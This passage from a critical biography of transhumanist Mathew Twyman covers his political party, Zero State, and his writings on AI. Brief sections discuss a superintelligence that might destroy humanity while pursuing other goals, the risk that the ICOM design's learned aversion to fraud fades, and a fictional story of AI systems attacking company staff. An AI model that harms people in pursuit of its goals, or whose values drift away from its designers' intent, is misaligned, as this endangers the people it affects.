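The first part of this is sound. Someone who says "why bother?" needs to be confident that human choices make no difference, and nobody has grounds for that confidence. But uncertainty alone doesn't show that founding a party is worthwhile. Suppose *q* is the probability that human choices decide the outcome, *d* is the amount by which the party's work changes the chance of a good outcome in that case, *V* is how much better a good outcome is than a bad one, and *c* is the downside of doing the work. The party is then better than doing nothing if *q* × *d* × *V* is greater than *c*. Twyman's "no harm" premise implies that *c* is zero, and he takes for granted that *d* is positive.

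Even if a good singularity is certain, volunteers who spend 25 years on a party lose time and money that they could have used to help people in the meantime. Twyman could answer that these losses are trivial beside *V*, and he would be right if the only alternative were doing nothing. The losses matter more when the party is compared with other projects, because the same people could have done technical research on safe AI or worked inside a larger party. The wager supports doing whatever most raises the chance of a good outcome, and Twyman had already said that, for some years at least, a party was not the most productive route.

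It is also far from certain that *d* is positive. Twyman hoped that political transhumanists would at least succeed in "blocking political interference". Some of that interference would presumably be safety rules, and if a bad singularity is the worst possible outcome, a government that slows a dangerous project may be the best protection available. A party that weakened such rules would make *d* negative, and if *V* is huge, the expected harm would be huge too. A clumsy party could also do less dramatic harm, such as turning the public against the whole subject. Several transhumanists thought that this was already happening in the United States.

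### The dispute with Istvan

Istvan's campaign focused on conquering death, and he toured the country in a coffin-shaped "Immortality Bus". On 2 October 2015 Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, published a petition against Istvan's candidacy. In *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan Istvan Candidacy*, Cannon (2015) accused Istvan of misrepresenting transhumanism, provoking needless hostility towards religion, and running his party alone. Two of Istvan's advisers had resigned within the previous week over his way of working.

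Twyman, who was also one of Istvan's advisers, at first urged loyalty and unity. Cannon replied that he valued unity too, but that it was impossible while the movement's best-known figure equated transhumanism with atheism and egoism. He added that the petition was not aimed at the other national parties.

Ten days later Twyman published his own open letter, which did not go as far as the petition. According to Vice's *The Transhumanist Movement Is Having an Identity Crisis*, he objected to Istvan's conduct, not his opinions. He said Istvan had been making "unilateral statements" as if he spoke for the Transhumanist Party, and had presented immortality as its central aim when not all transhumanists share it. Twyman still called him passionate and valued.

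Istvan dismissed the letter as a power grab. He compared the party to a startup that was too small for democracy, and said he would hand it over to the people once enough had signed up. He also claimed to have far more support than Twyman and to be a co-founder of the global party, whereas Twyman described him as merely a vocal advocate for it. Twyman claimed 500 members. Istvan thought he had made the number up, and the British party would not show Istvan any proof. The figure would have meant a nineteenfold increase in about seven months, though it may have included the non-voting supporters whom the party also accepted. Both men said their own national party was bigger, and Vice could not establish who was right.

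Americans could fairly have objected that a British leader had no standing in their politics. Twyman had no vote in the presidential election, and the American party was older than his own. His office in Transhumanist Party Global gave him little extra authority, since that body was mostly a collection of Facebook groups. The objection would be decisive if he had told Americans whom to support, but it is weaker against his narrower claim that Istvan could not speak for parties in other countries. Twyman was as well placed as anyone to make that claim. Still, Istvan had done more or less what the chapter recommended by moving ahead boldly without waiting for permission, though he left out the condition that members could shape policy.

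Hank Pellissier, who had interviewed Twyman in 2012 and had since been secretary of Istvan's party, complained that it was really a company with the legal status of a political action committee (a body that raises and spends campaign money) and that advertising it as a party was illegal. The Federal Election Commission declined to comment. Istvan later conceded that the commission had never approved his party. In Motherboard's *Revolutionary Politics Are Necessary for Transhumanism to Succeed*, he recalled throwing its manual of more than 100 pages into a bin, and argued that legitimacy comes from supporters, not officials. He also mocked the petition, whose organisers had lowered their target from 1,000 signatures to 100.

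The point about the petition was fair, but the small number of signatures against Istvan did not show support for him. Scientific American's *Turned Off by Trump and Clinton Vote for a Transhumanist for President* quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller, who knew of no transhumanist group that had endorsed Istvan apart from "his own one-man party".

### Resignation and the party's later history

The British party kept campaigning for a while. Vice's *Transhumanist Party UK* records that when the government was preparing to ban psychoactive substances, the party called for an exemption for "smart drugs", which people take to improve memory or concentration. But the party made little progress during 2016.

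In late October or early November 2016 the leader and deputy leader both resigned. The leader was almost certainly Twyman, who had held the post since the party's launch less than two years earlier. Wood, the treasurer, put the resignations down to the drawbacks of starting a new party in Britain. He said that first past the post made seats very hard to win, and that a party needed policies on many subjects outside its members' common ground, which caused arguments. He also thought that success in 25 years was too far away when so much else would change first. Twyman may have had other reasons. He had known about the electoral system and the 25-year timescale when he started, and had thought the effort worthwhile anyway.

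At about the same time, Istvan announced that he was giving up the chair of the American party. In Britain, Wood took charge as treasurer and offered refunds to anyone who had paid in the previous six months. He proposed to support sympathisers in all the existing parties and to keep the registration in case it proved useful.

Most of the other national parties had long since faded by early 2019, when the British party relaunched under joint leaders. Wood (2019), in *Feedback on what goals the UK should have in mind for 2035*, described 16 long-term goals that the party was considering in place of a normal manifesto. In an online survey, 84% of respondents approved the goal of a zero-waste Britain without changes, while only 32% did so for cryonics on the National Health Service. Twyman's advice to put the environment before immortality seems to have been good, although a goal of 90 healthy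 years on average was also popular, and the respondents were probably already sympathisers.

The party was looking for a leader again in April 2020. Live Forever Club's *Could you lead the Transhumanist Party UK?* (2020) summarises the advertisement, which still listed the three principles of 2015. Wood, who led the party twice, renamed it Transhumanist UK and then Future Surge, and for a time considered running for Mayor of London. In December 2023 he announced that he would close it and cancel its registration. He had concluded that under first-past-the-post voting a pressure group does better to seek allies in the existing parties.

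## Later projects and writings on the singularity, since 2016

After leaving the party, Twyman returned to Zero State and wrote more about artificial intelligence. He also moved to Germany and worked with a small group trying to build a conscious machine. There are fewer records of these years than of the party, and some are fiction written to look like news.

### Zero State again

In December 2017, about a year after the resignations, Twyman announced a relaunch of Zero State that would put projects ahead of theory. The relaunch involved a book, *Social Futurism and the Zero State*; a planned community in Stuttgart; and an alternate reality game, in which a story unfolds through real media and events and the players treat it as true.

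The Stuttgart plan addressed an obvious weakness in the first Zero State, which had promised mutual aid to people scattered across several countries. Members could send each other money or advice, but they could hardly look after one another when sick. A few dozen people in one city could do that without waiting for a worldwide movement.

The game was an odder choice, though it suited a virtual state, which exists only as long as enough people behave as if it does. Players could try being citizens before they had to commit to much. But outsiders cannot easily tell which announcements are part of the story, and people who join for the story may not want to organise anything afterwards.

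Twyman eventually said goodbye to the project in a post called "A Fond Farewell to ZS". The reasons he gave publicly concerned participation. The community and the game both needed active members, which made them more vulnerable to this problem than a book or a set of principles. He later used the name again in a post about a Zero State calendar.

### Metric Media and the subtler dangers of AI

Around the time of the relaunch, probably in 2017 or 2018, Twyman wrote for a company called Metric Media. His one clearly credited piece, *Killer AI, Black Mirrors, & Murphy's Law*, is an essay on the risks of technology with the byline Mathew Twyman. It appeared on the company's website and on Steemit, a blogging site that pays writers in cryptocurrency.

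He complained that the public debate about AI had split into two caricatures, people who had learned about AI from *The Terminator* and people who expected only benefits if governments left it alone. Those in between tended to discuss academic questions that armies and their contractors ignored. He accepted that rogue military systems and runaway industrial processes were real threats. But he thought a larger and more likely danger was that technology amplifies what people can do, and so also amplifies the flaws that have always made them hurt one another.

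His main example was *Black Mirror*, Charlie Brooker's television series about technology going wrong, whose stories include the torture and enslavement of simulated minds, and people who can remember and perceive things they would normally forget or miss. Twyman thought that such problems could quickly grow from nuisances into serious harm, and that they deserved attention from more than entertainers. He argued that this was already happening with Facebook, which governed a growing part of people's lives by rules they had no vote on, and could change those rules or experiment on users without asking. The complaint was fair, since in 2012 Facebook had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether it affected their moods.

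He was less fair to researchers when he wrote that almost all serious ones had missed this area of risk. By then, academics had been publishing for years on surveillance, biased algorithms and the power of online platforms. The criticism fits the narrower group who worked on human extinction, the researchers a transhumanist was most likely to meet.

Twyman thought "Friendly" AI, meaning AI designed to be safe and benevolent, was at best part of the answer, because an obedient, well-designed system can still help a cruel or careless person. He wanted society to agree on a general ethical vision, or at least on simple guidelines for lawmakers about what is acceptable. Otherwise, he warned, every possible development that people fail to guard against "will come to pass, in one way or another".

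Taken literally, this version of Murphy's Law is false, because many possible technologies fail for lack of money or interest. It also complicates his remedy, because he expected the worst problems to be ones nobody could yet properly conceive, and nobody can write a specific rule against those. A broad ethical vision might cover them, but the broader it is, the less it helps a lawmaker decide what to ban.

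Metric Media did not last long. The farewell post on its Steemit account, metric.media, titled *The Architect Is Coming For You (The End of Metric Media)*, describes a battle in Provo, Utah, between employees and AI systems controlled by a figure called the Architect. In the story, one person is dead, nearly all the staff are missing, and the parent company has cut off funding. In comments added to the report, "survivors" call the battle a slaughter. Only the loss of funding is believable, but it appears in the same story as the Architect's surveillance drones, so it is poor evidence of why the company closed. The post mentions the Trump White House, so it was written in 2017 at the earliest. It closely resembles an alternate reality game, but that is not enough to show that Twyman wrote it or that it belonged to Zero State.

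### Superintelligence as a rescue

In 2018 Twyman argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks, would save humanity. He began with the absence of any sign of life elsewhere. The universe is old and has an enormous number of planets, so if civilisations often arose and spread, some should be visible. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson proposed that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation spreading through space must be extremely improbable, and he called this barrier the Great Filter.

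If the barrier lies in the past, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, humanity has already been lucky. If it lies ahead, something destroys or halts nearly every civilisation that reaches roughly the present human stage. Twyman's candidate for the cause was convergent risk. War, for instance, makes it harder to cut emissions, and a damaged climate gives countries more to fight over. He concluded that humanity's way through was to merge with advanced technology, including superintelligence. He framed this as a contest in the title of one of his essays, "The Singularity vs. Convergent Risk".

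The conclusion follows only if the filter is ahead of us, convergent risk is that filter, and people cannot manage the risk without superintelligence. The silence of the sky does not support any of these claims on its own. A filter in the past would explain the silence just as well, and in that case the silence would not be evidence of danger from war or climate change. Those dangers are serious anyway, so Twyman could have made much of his case without the astronomy.

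Convergent risk is also a doubtful filter. A Great Filter has to stop almost every civilisation permanently. A war made worse by famine could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild over a few thousand years, a short delay on a galactic timescale. Humans have been able to wreck their civilisation since about 1945, and Twyman expected a singularity within decades that would bring a superintelligence to help them. If other species develop at a similar pace, convergent risk has only about a century to destroy nearly all of them before they get the same help. If many survive that century and merge with their machines, they should be spreading through space, which would leave the silence unexplained. Twyman could reply that merged civilisations turn inward and stay quiet, but that would explain the silence without a filter.

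The most serious objection is that superintelligence may be the catastrophe. A machine could kill people without hating them if it pursued some other goal and treated them as an obstacle or as material. The Great Filter helps Twyman somewhat here, because a machine that destroyed its makers would presumably outlive them and might spread through space. The silence of space is therefore a reason to doubt that this commonly happens elsewhere. But it is no reassurance about Earth, especially if there are few or no other civilisations to learn from.

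In 2015, Twyman had argued for political work partly on the ground that a bad singularity might be worse than extinction. That possibility makes it hard to defend superintelligence simply as the alternative to extinction.

Even if survival is all that counts, the choice is not only between building superintelligence and doing without it. People can also build it later. Let *b* be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity if people build it now, and *b′* the smaller chance if they first spend some decades making it safe. Let *x* be the chance that convergent risks destroy humanity during the wait. Waiting gives the better chance of survival if

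(1 − *x*)(1 − *b′*) > 1 − *b*.

Suppose *b* is 30%, *b′* is 10% and *x* is 10%. Building now gives a 70% chance of survival, while waiting gives 81%. If *x* rises to 30%, waiting gives only 63%, and Twyman's urgency is justified. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why he needed to establish that convergent risk is growing faster than people can learn to make superintelligence safe, not just that it is grave.

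The merger was presumably meant to reduce the danger, since a machine is less likely to discard humanity if humanity is part of it. But people would have to control the system well enough to merge with it on their own terms, which is much of the original safety problem. Twyman's essay for Metric Media also suggests another worry. If technology amplifies human cruelty and carelessness, a superintelligence joined to human minds could amplify them more than anything before it.

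The two positions are compatible if ethical guidelines come before superintelligence, but developing the guidelines first would take time, and the rescue argument assumes there is little. The *Black Mirror* essay is more persuasive because its central claim concerns things that were already happening and does not depend on knowing why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations.

### A design for a conscious machine

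Twyman also worked on the theory of such machines. *Biasing in an Independent Core Observer Model Artificial General Intelligence Cognitive Architecture* (Kelley and Twyman, 2020) discusses a design for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks a person can. The second author is listed as Mathew Twyman, one of the names in Twyman's biography on IAmTranshuman, and the subject matches his research on awareness and decision making. Twyman was a collaborator on the Independent Core Observer Model, which David Kelley had designed and had been publishing on for several years.

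The model is an attempt to build a machine that makes choices based on something like feelings. One part of the system breaks incoming information into concepts and attaches emotional values to them, drawing on earlier experience. Only the items that matter most reach the core, which plays the role of conscious attention. They change the core's emotional state, which guides what the system does next. The outcome then alters the emotional values for future use. The design draws substantially on global workspace theory, a psychological account in which many unconscious processes compete and the winner becomes available to the whole mind.

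Kelley's system would refuse a request for help with a fraud only if it found the idea of fraud unpleasant enough, whereas a conventional program might check the request against a list of forbidden acts. Its designers therefore need to influence what it finds unpleasant, which the title calls "biasing". They give the system initial emotional associations, a hierarchy of needs, and an ethical theory by Kelley in which a being's moral worth depends on whether it is fully sapient and sentient.

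This could handle unforeseen cases better than a list of rules. It is also less predictable, because the associations change with experience and a designer cannot be sure that the original aversion will last. Emotions and moral training do not stop all people from committing fraud either.

In an earlier paper, for a 2019 Stanford symposium on conscious AI, the same two authors made the larger claim that an ICOM system's subjective experience can be measured objectively. They mainly offered definitions as a basis for later research, treating experience as something that happens from the point of view of the system's core and that engineers can measure from the outside. But a definition cannot show that the core has a point of view. Somebody could define a thermostat's discomfort as the gap between its setting and the room's temperature, and measure that gap to a tenth of a degree, without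 giving anyone a reason to believe that thermostats suffer.

The best-known system based on the model was Uplift, from AGI Laboratory, a group of researchers and engineers established in 2016. The group says Uplift ran from mid-2019 to January 2022. Its last milestone was a 13-page report of policy advice for a small country, which covered more than half a dozen fields and cited sources. The group then began rebuilding the system under the name Norn, so that it could work in real time and grow as needed.

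That was a respectable result for a small team in early 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. It is weak evidence of consciousness, because a system can write a report without being conscious. Uplift was also a "mediated" system, in which people contributed to the machine's thinking while it worked, so it is hard to separate its ability from theirs. Twyman's documented contribution is to the theory, and it is unclear whether he helped to build or run Uplift.

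### Stuttgart and Blackstar Systems

By November 2019 Twyman was living and working in Stuttgart. His IAmTranshuman profile from that month lists all his current projects under Blackstar Systems, which it describes as a think tank, but mentions no staff or publications. The name resembles two others he used, Asterion Blackstar and the title of his book *The Black Star*, so Blackstar may have been mainly a label for his own work. His other biography on the site describes him as a UK-based consultant, but it was probably written before he moved.

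The profile lists interests including music, graphics, video, performance and games as art, with the common theme of "accelerating human evolution in a technological world". Twyman still expected a singularity, which he saw as a brief period of deep transition. His political interest was now in how technology disrupts social systems.

There is little public record of him after that. His last reliably dated work is the February 2020 paper with Kelley. It came out in a series for conference papers, so he may have finished it in 2019. Public statements by him from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.
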